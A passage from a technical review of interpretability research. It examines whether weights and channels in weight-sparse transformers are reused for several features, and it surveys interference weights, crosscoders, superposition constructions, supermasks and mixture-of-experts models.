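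These weights are parts of one function, since the neuron is active only for numbers and there is no sign that it also represents anything unrelated. Its activation could still carry more information than its label describes. If the input weights for one, two and three digits had sizes in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, the neuron would still represent one feature, but its value would indicate the length of the number, much as the bracket channel has different levels for different depths.

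A reused neuron would look similar from the input side, though. If five of the nine weights responded to numbers and four to closing brackets, each weight would have a clean rule even though the neuron carried two features. To detect such reuse, a researcher would have to check whether the components that read the neuron also read a flag, but the case study covers only the inputs.

### A speech-verb neuron with five kinds of input

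Neuron 2461 in the second layer of the sparse story model appears to detect speech verbs. Its activation before the GELU averages −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, occur at words such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". The lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, occur mostly at "is" and "are".

The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights, but only 20 have effects large enough to measure on 5,000 stories. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted those 20 into five groups.

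| Group | Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-verb activators | 6 | "said", "whispered", "shouted" |
| Mental-verb suppressors | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Modal-verb suppressor | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Punctuation gates | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Specific-token gates | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The modal-verb suppressor, one of the weights in the table, failed the test. Its rule has a recovery of only 0.27, and the researchers gave the weight that role partly because it fits in with its neighbours.

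A weight's rule can differ from its neuron's label, as it does for the suppressors. Suppose "said" and "thought" share a channel that raises the neuron's input by 4, from −2 to 2. A suppressor that subtracts 4 at "thought" brings the input back to −2, where the GELU gives about −0.05. Without the suppressor, the neuron gives about 1.95 at "thought", as it does at "said". The suppressor matters at "thought" because it keeps the neuron quiet there, so its rule describes a feature that the neuron does not carry.

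The first three groups are parts of one function, since a detector of speech verbs has to accept some words and reject similar ones. The punctuation weights could belong to it too, as commas often stand next to speech verbs in stories. The weights for "as" and for verbs of physical action are the best candidates for a second role, but they may also be suppressors, or they may act on phrases such as "she said as she ran". The neuron's high activations are concentrated on speech verbs, so there is no sign that it carries a second feature.

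The limits of the test are also easiest to see with the punctuation weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that these weights explain much of the low activation at "is" and "are", which in these stories tend to come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. But an MLP processes each token separately, so a weight that acts only at a comma cannot lower the neuron's activation at the next word. Attention would have to carry information about the comma forward to "is", and the weight would have to act there too.

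Ablation would not reveal this even if it happened. Suppose the weight contributes −2 to an activation of −7 at "is". Without it the activation is −5, and the GELU turns both values into nearly zero. The model's prediction stays the same, so "is" does not appear in the rule. As the researchers say, the test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. A weight could therefore do most of its subtracting at words where it doesn't affect the output.

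### Quotes that depend on earlier tokens

The third case is a weight in the string-closing circuit that makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while the string is still open. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, while the best rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

A score of −0.98 is much worse than a random rule would get. If it comes from the recovery, restoring the weight only at the selected tokens raises the loss above the intact model's by 1.98 times as much as removing the weight everywhere. In that case, the weight makes predictions at those tokens worse overall and helps at other tokens. The same quote character may open a string in one place and close it in another, so a rule that depends on the character alone treats both cases the same.

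This weight has one described function, which is to keep an open string from closing too early, and earlier tokens determine whether that function applies. Context-dependent reuse would require a second useful function outside open strings. The places where the weight does harm are poor evidence of one, because training favours weights that lower the loss. These harmful effects look more like interference. Some doubt remains because OpenAI has not released the model's training data. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code, and an effect that is harmful there may have been useful in training.

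They also tested the input weights of the circuit's two neurons, which they describe as a double-quote neuron (863) and a single-quote neuron (2790). Three of the double-quote neuron's four weights score 0.99 or more, though the effect of one of these is too small to trust. The fourth scores 0. The rules cover different places where double quotes occur, including strings after an equals sign, dictionary entries and docstrings. Like the inputs of the number neuron, these are parts of one function. For one of the single-quote neuron's weights, the rule covers quoted items in a list and scores only 0.34, so most of that weight's effect falls outside the rule.

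This is compatible with the detector and classifier that Gao and colleagues describe. Each neuron can represent one kind of quote while two residual channels combine their activations. The channel that holds the sum is then the detector, and the one that holds the difference is the classifier.

### Reuse that the test would miss

None of the three cases shows context-dependent reuse, but such reuse can still occur when the weights have clean rules. In the invented circuit with a flag g, for example, the neurons ReLU(c + g − 1) and ReLU(c − g) recover a and b from one channel c.

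The weight from c to the first neuron matters only when a is present. When g = 1 and a = 1, the neuron outputs 1 with the weight and 0 without it. When g = 0 and b = 1, it outputs 0 either way. A rule for a would therefore score 1. In the same way, the weight from c to the second neuron matters only when b is present, and the weights that write a and b to the channel also have one role each. All of these weights pass the test, although the channel between them carries two features.

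The reuse would be visible only in processing that both features share. If c passes through a chain of weights before the two neurons separate the results, each weight in the chain matters for a in one context and for b in the other. If the two effects are equal, a rule for a alone scores 0.5 and fails. But the rule can be any Python function, including "a or b", which scores 1, so the weight could pass the test with a rule that joins two unrelated features.

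Published rules are short, with a median of 186 characters for the Python model and 162 for the sparse story model, but still long enough to state two alternatives. Many are lists of tokens. A list such as `import` and `from` clearly describes one property, but another that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention contains the fragments `th`, `ode` and `b`, which have nothing obvious in common. One could count how many passing rules join unrelated conditions, and how often the weight still passes when the rule may keep only one of them, but the paper does not report this.

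The rates also cover only weights in MLP layers. The researchers show one attention weight with a clear rule but did not measure how common such weights are. A weight that produces an attention value can also affect tokens far from the one where it acts. So the test does not cover the roles that attention determines at run time.

### Weights without a rule

About 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from the Python model, and 90% of those from the sparse story model, are not robustly interpretable. The test can't determine whether a weight failed because it has several roles or for another reason. Reuse would be common if most of them failed because they had several roles, but there is good evidence for at least two other causes.

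Some weights fail because the rules are too simple. Most rules test a single token, some also test its neighbour, and the longer ones rarely involve more than two or three adjacent tokens. The researchers found no rules that track a state, such as whether a string has been opened. A weight that depends on the nesting depth of a long list would probably fail, since the language model is shown only eight tokens on either side, which may not include the brackets. The weight in the string circuit passed only once longer rules were available. The large differences between language models also suggest that some failing weights have rules that Gemini 3 Flash did not find.

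Unfamiliar text may add to the failures. When Lin and colleagues built a visual guide to the Python model, they found that ordinary code has comments, names and strings containing words the model had never seen in training. These words meant that the examples that activated its units most strongly made little sense, so they replaced the unfamiliar text. CodeParrot contains similar code. The model's loss on CodeParrot is 2.34 nats per token, well below the 3.70 nats on English stories, so the text is suitable overall. Individual weights may still behave oddly on unfamiliar words.

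Many other weights, including most of the speech-verb neuron's input weights, have effects too small to measure. The effects of single weights range from above 10⁻³ nats per token to below 10⁻⁶, where numerical noise dominates. Because the score divides by ΔCE, an error of 10⁻⁶ changes the score by 0.01 when the effect is 10⁻⁴, but by 1 when the effect is 10⁻⁶.

Small effects cannot be the whole explanation, however, because only about a quarter of the sparse models' weights with effects of at least 10⁻⁴ are robustly interpretable. The other three quarters are the ones to examine for multiple roles. A useful check would be to group the tokens that each weight affects and write a separate rule for each group. If a weight has two roles, the rules should have nothing in common, but if it has one complicated role, it should be possible to combine them into a longer rule.

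The weights with tiny effects are less likely to have hidden uses. Two weights may do the same job, so removing either one changes little. Others may have no job at all, because training keeps a fixed number of nonzero weights in each matrix whether or not the model needs them. Gao and colleagues suspect that their minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron keeps some irrelevant neurons alive and makes randomly chosen units look less monosemantic.

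## Features spread over the residual stream

The limit on nonzero weights does not apply directly to the residual stream. A single weight can have a clear rule even when the feature it serves is spread over several residual channels, because each channel has its own weights and each of them may pass the test. Researchers have to look at many channels together to find such features.

### Sparser channels and smeared concepts

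The residual stream becomes sparser anyway when Gao and colleagues tighten the weight limit. Its values are rarely exactly zero, so they measure sparsity by kurtosis rather than by counting zeros. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher for a quantity that is usually near zero but sometimes large.

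A channel that is 0 on most tokens, and +1 or −1 equally often on the remaining share p, has a kurtosis of 1/p. If the channel is instead the sum of n independent features of this kind, its kurtosis is 3 + (1/p − 3)/n.

| What the channel carries | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One feature, active on 1% of tokens | 100 |
| One feature, active on 2% of tokens | 50 |
| Two features, 1% each, never together | 50 |
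| Two features, 1% each, independent | 51.5 |
| A hundred features, 1% each, independent | 4.0 |

When a hundred features each contribute to a channel, the channel's activations have an almost normal distribution. Rising kurtosis is therefore good evidence that fewer features contribute to each channel. It is much weaker evidence about context-dependent reuse, because two features that are active in separate contexts produce the same kurtosis as one feature that is active twice as often.

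Some concepts in the more complex circuits are spread over several nodes, which is less favourable evidence. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition across groups of a few nodes may be fundamentally advantageous, in which case more training would not remove it. Alternatively, they suggest, the models may be too narrow. They have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features, often have millions. Gao and colleagues also think weight sparsity may need to be combined with other constraints, such as routing tokens to different experts.

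Their finding that larger models with the same weight L0 have smaller circuits favours the second explanation, but only indirectly, because small circuits can still share channels.

Widening a model to the scale of a sparse autoencoder would also be hard at present. With a million channels and four million neurons in each MLP, the minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron would require 16 million nonzero weights in each layer's MLP input matrix, or 128 million over eight layers. Gao and colleagues say it remains a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They could drop the minimum, which they aren't sure they would use again, but many neurons would then probably die.

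### A weight that never helps

Smearing makes a network hard to read partly because of virtual weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured these weights in a one-layer dense transformer with 256 residual channels, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. The model has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices.

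The MLP's neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers replaced them with a transcoder, a wider substitute trained to predict the MLP's output from a few active features at a time. They then wrote out every direct connection between the 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the features and the outputs.

| Virtual weights | Calculation | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
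| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input to output through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to feature through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Query with key | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The model can't set each of these numbers separately, because they all pass through the same 256 channels.

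In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict the final `E` after the token `IN`. The largest virtual weight from `IN` directly to an output favours `utions`, a token that never follows `IN` in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

Such a weight can easily arise by accident. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/16. If the 4,096 output directions were random, the one closest to a given input direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.22, three and a half times as large. The directions in a trained model aren't random, but the calculation shows why the largest weight from a token need not mean anything.

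The model still gets the word right because its other contributions outweigh this one. The direct path as a whole gives its highest score to ` Mrs`, attention to `ely` and the MLP to `ATION`. `E` is the only continuation that all three score fairly high.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's predictions, estimated as a KL divergence. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

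For a weight that adds w to the score of one output token, both measures depend on the probability p that the model gives to that token. At a position where the weight acts,

- effectiveness = ½ w² p (1 − p)
- change in loss on removal = ln(1 − p(1 − e^−w)), plus w if the token is the correct one

A weight's size alone is a poor guide to what it does. A weight of 3 that boosts a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. The effectiveness is 0.105, more than 200 times as much, for a weight of 1 that boosts a token with a probability of 0.3.

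If the first token is never correct, removing its weight lowers the loss by about 0.0001 nats each time. Removing the second weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when its token is correct and lowers it by 0.21 nats otherwise. If the token is correct 30% of the time, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.09 nats on average, even though the weight makes the prediction worse at 70% of positions. So a weight that helps on average can raise the loss in many contexts without having a second role there.

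In the trained model, the weight from `IN` to `utions` is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts `T` first and `E` second. In other cases the largest weights are useful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in French and similar languages has its largest weights on Arabic script. Even after the researchers ranked that feature's weights by effectiveness, some harmful ones remained among the helpful ones.

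The largest weights into a feature can be misleading about what activates it. One feature, for example, is active on new lines in lists of code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Attention to nearby code tokens activates the feature, while strongly negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens keep it inactive on those tokens. Explaining when the feature is active therefore requires both the direct weights and the context-dependent signal from attention.

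### Too many helpful weights

Many virtual weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 45% raises it by 0.00015 nats per token. Removing 70% raises it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% by 0.07, which Turner and colleagues round to 0.1. The whole model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a uniform guess. But the model performs much worse if only 1% of the virtual weights remain, which is roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

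To estimate how many weights help the model, the researchers tested 7,765 chosen at random. Removing the weight raised the loss in 47.6% of cases, which would be about 158 million weights in the whole model. Many of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the weights still pass a significance test.

A looser standard is the number of weights that account for most of the total benefit. About 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of it, and 13.6% provide 99%. These percentages still amount to 8 million and 45 million virtual weights, while the model has 2.9 million parameters.

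Harmful weights were numerous in the sample, but their combined harm was only about 8% of the combined benefit of the helpful ones. Within each kind of virtual weight, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing interference alone would make the model cleaner but not readable, because too many useful connections would remain.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of units. If the model groups tokens, for example by language or part of speech, a few connections between groups could replace thousands between tokens. Some of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, which would also add connections. So the number of helpful weights does not directly measure how much superposition the model contains.

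### What carries over to weight-sparse models

The pressure that creates interference weights is weaker in the models of Gao and colleagues. The tiny dense model has 16 tokens for every residual channel. Their Python models have 2,048 tokens, and most have 2,048 channels, which is one token per channel. The dense table of token pairs also removes the need for connections like the one from `IN` to `utions`, because training sets each entry of the table directly. Nothing in training pushes the entry for a pair that never occurs toward a large positive value.

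Connections between neurons have no such table. Suppose that each MLP is four times as wide as the stream and that the nonzero weights fall at random. An 8-layer model with 1 weight in 100 nonzero has about 2.7 million real weights in its MLPs and about 340 million nonzero virtual weights between neurons in different layers. That ratio, about 125 to 1, is close to the tiny dense model's. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, there are about 270,000 real weights and 3.8 million virtual ones, or 14 to 1. The stricter limit therefore removes most of the accidental connections that the looser one leaves in place.

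The limit on activations may also help, since it often removes weak interference before a component reads it, much as the ReLU does in ordinary superposition.

Nobody seems to have measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of virtual weights in a weight-sparse transformer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested real weights and found that a few were harmful in some contexts. Harmful virtual weights are a different problem, because a virtual weight can be useless even if both of the real weights that produce it are useful elsewhere. If channel 7 carries one feature from neuron A to neuron B and another from neuron C to neuron D, all four real weights are useful, but the virtual weights from A to D and from C to B may be interference.

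The measurement would also be harder than in the tiny model. Normalisation and the limit on activations change with the input, so a product of matrices would no longer describe a connection exactly. With eight layers, one neuron can also affect another through the layers between them.

### Looking for features across layers

A feature may be spread over layers as well as channels. In a preliminary 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders to find such features. A sparse autoencoder is usually trained on one layer, so separate autoencoders must each learn a feature that persists across layers. A crosscoder uses one sparse vector of feature activations, a, for several layers. It reconstructs the residual stream at layer ℓ as D_ℓ a plus a constant vector. Each column of D_ℓ corresponds to one feature, and the norm of that column shows how strongly the feature appears at layer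 ℓ.

Shi and colleagues describe several versions of the crosscoder. One reads from and writes to every layer it covers. Causal versions read from one layer and reconstruct later layers, and some also reconstruct the layer they read. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder of the first kind reconstructed activations better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. But with a large training budget, it needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to do equally well.

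The column lengths need careful interpretation because the residual stream keeps whatever a layer writes until a later layer cancels it. If layer 2 writes a feature and no other layer changes it, the feature's column has the same length at every later depth, even though only one layer produced it. If layer 2 writes half of the feature and layer 3 writes the rest, the column doubles in length at layer 3, and an intervention like the one on channel 1249 is needed to tell whether layer 3 is only amplifying the feature.

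*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) also uses a crosscoder to locate features, but in transformers with several parallel residual streams. It trains the crosscoder on all the streams at a given layer and assigns each feature to the stream in which its column is longest. Most features end up in one dominant stream at a time, which agrees with direct measurements of where the model reads and writes. However, this method can hide how a feature is spread across streams, because one with column lengths of 0.51 and 0.49 in two streams is assigned only to the first.

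Published examples of a crosscoder or an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on a weight-sparse model are hard to find. Either could be used to test for smearing by counting the large entries in each learned feature's decoder column. Most features should have one large entry if each channel carries one feature, and several if concepts are spread over a few channels.

Reuse would be harder to detect this way. In the invented circuit, channel c carries feature a when the flag is on and feature b when it is off. A single learned feature that equals c reconstructs the channel as well as two separate ones would, without activating more features on any token. The training objective therefore does little to favor separating a from b. The autoencoder may still separate them if a nearly always occurs with the flag, because one learned feature can then represent both a and the flag. Otherwise, a result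 with one channel per learned feature could look monosemantic even though channels are reused.

The closest existing work is Gao and colleagues' *bridges*, which connect a weight-sparse model to a dense one. Each bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's channels, keeps the largest values and translates them back. They point out that a bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's residual activations. They train the sparse model so that a mixture of its layers and the dense model's layers still predicts well.

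In one test, Gao and colleagues changed a sparse channel that indicates quote type from double to single. After they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second channel, which is strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, had a weaker effect on whether the dense model predicted a colon. One sparse channel can therefore stand for a direction that mixes many channels of a dense model. The experiment doesn't show whether the sparse channel has other meanings outside the task. Gao and colleagues suggest using such pairs of models to study superposition and interference weights in dense models.

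### Codes that share neurons

If a little superposition helps even under a weight limit, some computation should need fewer weights when its features overlap. The best-known theoretical constructions overlap features to save neurons, so the number of connections they need matters here.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that has to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Each input is 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at once. As Shi and colleagues describe the construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of its inputs are 1. Averaging the activations of the neurons that receive both inputs in a pair indicates whether both are 1.

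The number of connections needed depends on how many neurons each pair of inputs must share. With 2,048 inputs and 8,192 neurons, the dimensions of an MLP in the calculation above, each neuron must connect to about 72 inputs for an average pair to share ten neurons. When ten inputs are on at once, the average reading is then about 1.28 for a pair that is on and 0.31 for a pair with one member on, so a cut-off between these values separates most cases. If each neuron connects to only 20 inputs, as at 1 weight in 100, the average pair shares 0.8 neurons. At the minimum of four inputs, it shares 0.03. The sparsest models therefore could not use such a code for all pairs, but they could use it for a few chosen pairs.

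Weight-sparse networks would also gain little from computing features with shared neurons. A dedicated neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) computes one AND with four nonzero parameters: two input weights, a bias and an output weight. Reading the same result from ten shared neurons takes ten output weights, not counting input weights and biases.

| For all 2.1 million pairs | Shared code | Dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
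| Neurons | 8,192 | 2.1 million |
| Input weights | 0.6 million | 4.2 million |
| Output weights | 21 million | 2.1 million |

The network does need fewer input weights. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same problem, a network with sparse inputs can reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations. But the extra weights needed on the output side far outnumber those saved on the input side. If the rest of the network uses only some of the pairs, dedicated neurons do even better, because the network can leave out the other pairs.

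A trained network described by Shi and colleagues has the same imbalance. The network, studied by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. When trained to minimise the squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more, it learned a code in which each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features.

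A neuron in a weight-sparse model can easily have 10 to 12 connections, so the weight limit doesn't rule out this code. The code halves the number of neurons, but it needs between 500 and 600 input weights, whereas 100 separate neurons would need 100.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, keep the inputs and outputs in overlapping codes too, so that one layer can feed the next. They consider network designs whose parameters can be set to compute any list of d′ pairwise ANDs. They prove that specifying these parameters takes a number of bits at least proportional to d′ log d′ in the worst case. A layer can represent a number of features exponential in its width, but under their assumptions a design of fixed depth can compute only about as many features as the square of its width.

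Their own construction uses about √d′ log d′ neurons and d′ log² d′ parameters. Ignoring constant factors, a million ANDs would take 400 million parameters, spread over 20,000 neurons with 20,000 parameters each. With separate inputs and outputs, a million dedicated neurons would need about 4 million parameters. The constants could change these figures a good deal, but a neuron with a few dozen connections has far fewer than this design uses.

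These constructions give little support to the idea that ordinary superposition helps under a weight limit. They do not prove that it never helps, since someone may find a code with fewer connections. They also are not evidence about the kind of reuse in the invented circuit, because each AND is a different calculation, with no long chain for two pairs to share.

### The same weights over more neurons

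The second explanation for why concepts are spread over the residual stream, that the models are too narrow, is easier to test. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and distributed them across more neurons (*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, 2026).

Their simplest task has 32 inputs in eight groups of four, and the answer is yes if all four inputs in any group are on. They trained a network with eight hidden neurons and then split each neuron in two. The two halves receive different inputs, so the split adds no input weights. It does duplicate the output weights, so they removed the smallest weights to return to the original number, then continued training.

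The original network was right on 78.7% of test cases. Splitting the inputs at random raised this to 88.7%, and keeping each group of four together raised it to 99.4%. The groups also overlapped less in the network's weights.

Even a random split helps because it is less likely to keep all the inputs of two groups together than those of one group. Two groups interfere fully when all eight of their inputs reach the same neuron. After a random split into two, the chance that all eight stay together is about 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, while the chance that one group's four inputs stay together is 1 in 8. With eight original neurons, about a third of the groups would have no neuron that reads all four inputs, which may be why the random split does worse than the informed one.

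Kong and colleagues found similar gains in image classifiers, mostly when the original network had few neurons for its task. In these classifiers, a random split worked about as well as one based on the network's own weights, so their method for guessing the groups probably didn't find the true features. They also trained a control network with the same number of neurons and weights, but let the halves of a neuron share inputs. This control network generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the improvement.

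This supports the view that some smearing would disappear in a wider model with the same number of weights. But with eight original neurons, the gains levelled off at about 16 groups. Kong and colleagues haven't tested transformers, where features can also mix through attention and the shared residual stream.

The task favours separation because each input belongs to one group and no two groups need any processing in common. Using one neuron for two groups in different contexts therefore does not help the network. A better test of reuse would require the same long calculation for both features in a pair, with a flag to tell them apart, and then widen the network while keeping the number of weights fixed. If the two features still shared units when the network had ample room for both, a lack of width could not explain the sharing.

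## Networks in which the context chooses the weights

In weight-sparse models, researchers have to infer any context-dependent reuse of units from activations and ablations. Other networks have such reuse built in, because the task or the current token determines which weights are used. This selection is explicit, so researchers can record it directly instead of searching thousands of channels for one that indicates the context.

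### One random network and many masks

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, wanted a network to learn many tasks in turn without forgetting. Ordinary training does this badly, because each new task overwrites weights that earlier tasks depend on. Their solution is never to train the weights at all. Each weight starts at random as +c or −c, where c is a constant for its layer, and stays there. For each task i, the network learns only a mask Mⁱ, a table of ones and zeros with one entry per weight. It then computes

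p = f(x, W ⊙ Mⁱ)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so a zero in the mask removes a weight.

The training code finds a sparse mask by giving each weight an adjustable score and keeping only the highest-scoring weights. It then passes gradients to the scores as if this selection step weren't there. The procedure is similar to the pruning used to find circuits in weight-sparse models.

Wortsman and colleagues divided ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into 100 tasks of ten classes each. They used one random network and 100 masks, and reached an average accuracy of 86.4% with 65.5 MB of storage and 89.6% with 195 MB. Separately trained networks reached 92.6% but took up 10.2 GB.

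The subnetworks are sparse. The code stores positions in a mask as two-byte numbers, so 65.5 MB can hold the positions of at most about 330,000 weights per task, or 1 in 76 of the network's 25 million. If the masks were random at that density, a given weight would belong to 1.3 of the 100 masks on average, but a unit with 1,024 incoming weights would keep about 13 of them in every task and would almost never lose them all. Trained masks aren't random, and their density varies by layer, but units should still be shared across far more tasks than individual weights are. Each subnetwork has about the same sparsity as the less sparse models of Gao and colleagues, yet nearly every unit is used in all 100 tasks, with different inputs in each.

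Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy, not what single units represent, so a unit may still detect much the same thing in several tasks. Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images that they split into 20 tasks, show some sign of this. When they started each new mask from the average of the earlier ones, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.7% with the same storage.

### Finding the task from the output

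In those experiments, the user specifies which mask to apply. Wortsman and colleagues also infer the task from the input alone. Their method mixes all k masks in equal shares, αᵢ = 1/k, and measures the entropy of the output, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. The right mask should make the output confident, so the method uses a single gradient to find the mask whose share αᵢ, if increased, would lower the entropy fastest.

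Suppose a one-layer network has two classes and two masks. The right mask alone would put the first class ahead by 4, and the wrong mask alone would put the second class ahead by 1. An equal mixture puts the first class ahead by 1.5, so increasing the right mask's share makes the output more confident, and the method picks that mask. If the wrong mask instead put the second class ahead by 6, the mixture would favour the second class by 1 and the method would pick the wrong mask. Wortsman and colleagues report this limitation on harder problems, where task inference fails because networks are too confident on data from the wrong task.

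The method works well on simple tasks. MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits, and shuffling the pixels in a fixed way makes a new task. Wortsman and colleagues trained masks for 2,500 such tasks in a network with only 400 hidden units. From a single image, the network correctly identified both the task and the digit 93.45% of the time, compared with 94.71% accuracy for separately trained networks.

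This success depends on spare outputs that no task uses. Training makes each mask keep these outputs low on its own data, which helps reveal a wrong mask. In a wider network with 250 tasks, accuracy was 57.0% with 25 outputs and 95.7% with 200. Similar tasks are also harder to tell apart. For 36 tasks that differed only by rotations of 10 degrees, Wortsman and colleagues used 128 images at a time and ruled out half of the remaining masks at each step. The network then reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for separate networks.

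The network can learn without a signal that a new task has begun. If no mask stands out from the others, the method treats the data as a new task and starts another mask. Accuracy was still 93.45% after 2,000 tasks. It fell to 92.54% at 2,500 tasks, where the researchers had capped the number of masks.

In the experiment with 2,500 tasks, the code kept every weight with a score above zero. The scores start out evenly spread around zero, so the masks keep about half of the weights at first. Because the masks aren't especially sparse, the experiment doesn't show that thousands of sparse subnetworks can share units. Only the experiments on photographs controlled the sparsity.

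The masks also hold everything the network has learned, since its weights are random and can be recreated from a single seed. The context signal is a mask with one bit for every weight. With 500 outputs the network has 315,200 weights, so 2,500 masks take about 99 MB. In a weight-sparse transformer, the context signal has to come from the model's own activations and reach other units through a few weights. Supermasks therefore show that units can serve many contexts without interference, but not that a transformer could do this with so few weights.

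### Many models in one set of weights

A smaller context signal is possible if the network tolerates some interference. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, add the weights of K models together. In the simplest version, each model has a key cᵢ, a random list of +1s and −1s with one entry per input. They multiply the columns of the model's weight matrix by its key before adding it to the total. To use model k, they multiply the input by the same key:

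W(c_k ⊙ x) = W_k x + interference

The signs of model k cancel, because (−1)² = 1. The other models keep random signs, so their contributions largely cancel in the sum. For M inputs and models of similar size, the variance of the interference grows roughly as (K − 1)/M.

For a layer with 784 inputs and 300 outputs, a key needs 784 signs, while a mask needs 235,200 bits. With keys, though, accuracy falls as more models share the weights. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two methods on shuffled digits, using the most accurate type of key, which is a rotation instead of a list of signs. They told only the network with keys which task it faced.

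| Tasks learned | Masks, task not given (%) | Keys, task given (%) | Separate networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| 50 | 93.7 | 83.6 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 93.7 | 64.6 | 95.0 |
| 250 | 93.6 | 36.7 | 94.9 |

This network has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. With two layers of 1,024 units each, the keys did better, at 61.1% after 250 tasks. That fits the formula, which gives (K − 1)/M = 0.83 for 300 inputs and 0.24 for 1,024. In Cheung and colleagues' own tests with 50 tasks, a network with hidden layers of 2,048 units lost almost none of its accuracy on the first task.

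A limit on the number of nonzero weights would prevent most of this. If 50 models each have 1 nonzero weight in 100, at random positions, about 40% of the weights in their sum are nonzero. To stay within the limit, the models would have to share the same connections, which would then have to suit all of them.

Shi and colleagues leave such work out of their survey of superposition because it combines whole models within one set of weights, rather than features within one network. Keys can also separate inputs instead of models. *MIMONets* (2023) multiplies each of several inputs by a different key, adds the results and runs a single network on the sum.

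### Superposition inside experts

Mixture-of-experts models are the most common networks today in which the context chooses the weights. A set of separate MLPs, called experts, replaces the single MLP in a layer. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. Gao and colleagues class such models as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero, but each token uses only a fraction of them. Unlike supermasks, experts share no weights, but they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

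Experts may have less superposition than dense networks. A dense network computes every neuron on every input, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes computation most of the time. Routing removes much of this waste because the network runs only the experts that the router selects. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that superposition might help explain why mixture-of-experts models perform well.

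*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea by extending the toy model of superposition. The input is a list of 100 independent features, most of them zero. Each expert compresses the list into a few numbers and reconstructs it with a ReLU. A linear router picks k experts, and the output is a weighted sum of their reconstructions. Each of the four models has 20 hidden dimensions in total.

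| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts used per input | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

They measure superposition as the number of features per dimension,

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where m is the number of dimensions per expert, pₑ is how much the model uses expert e, and ‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of its matrix. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to this sum, so it roughly counts the features in the expert. A result above 1 means superposition. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the experts became more numerous. The models with experts tended to stop at about one feature per dimension.

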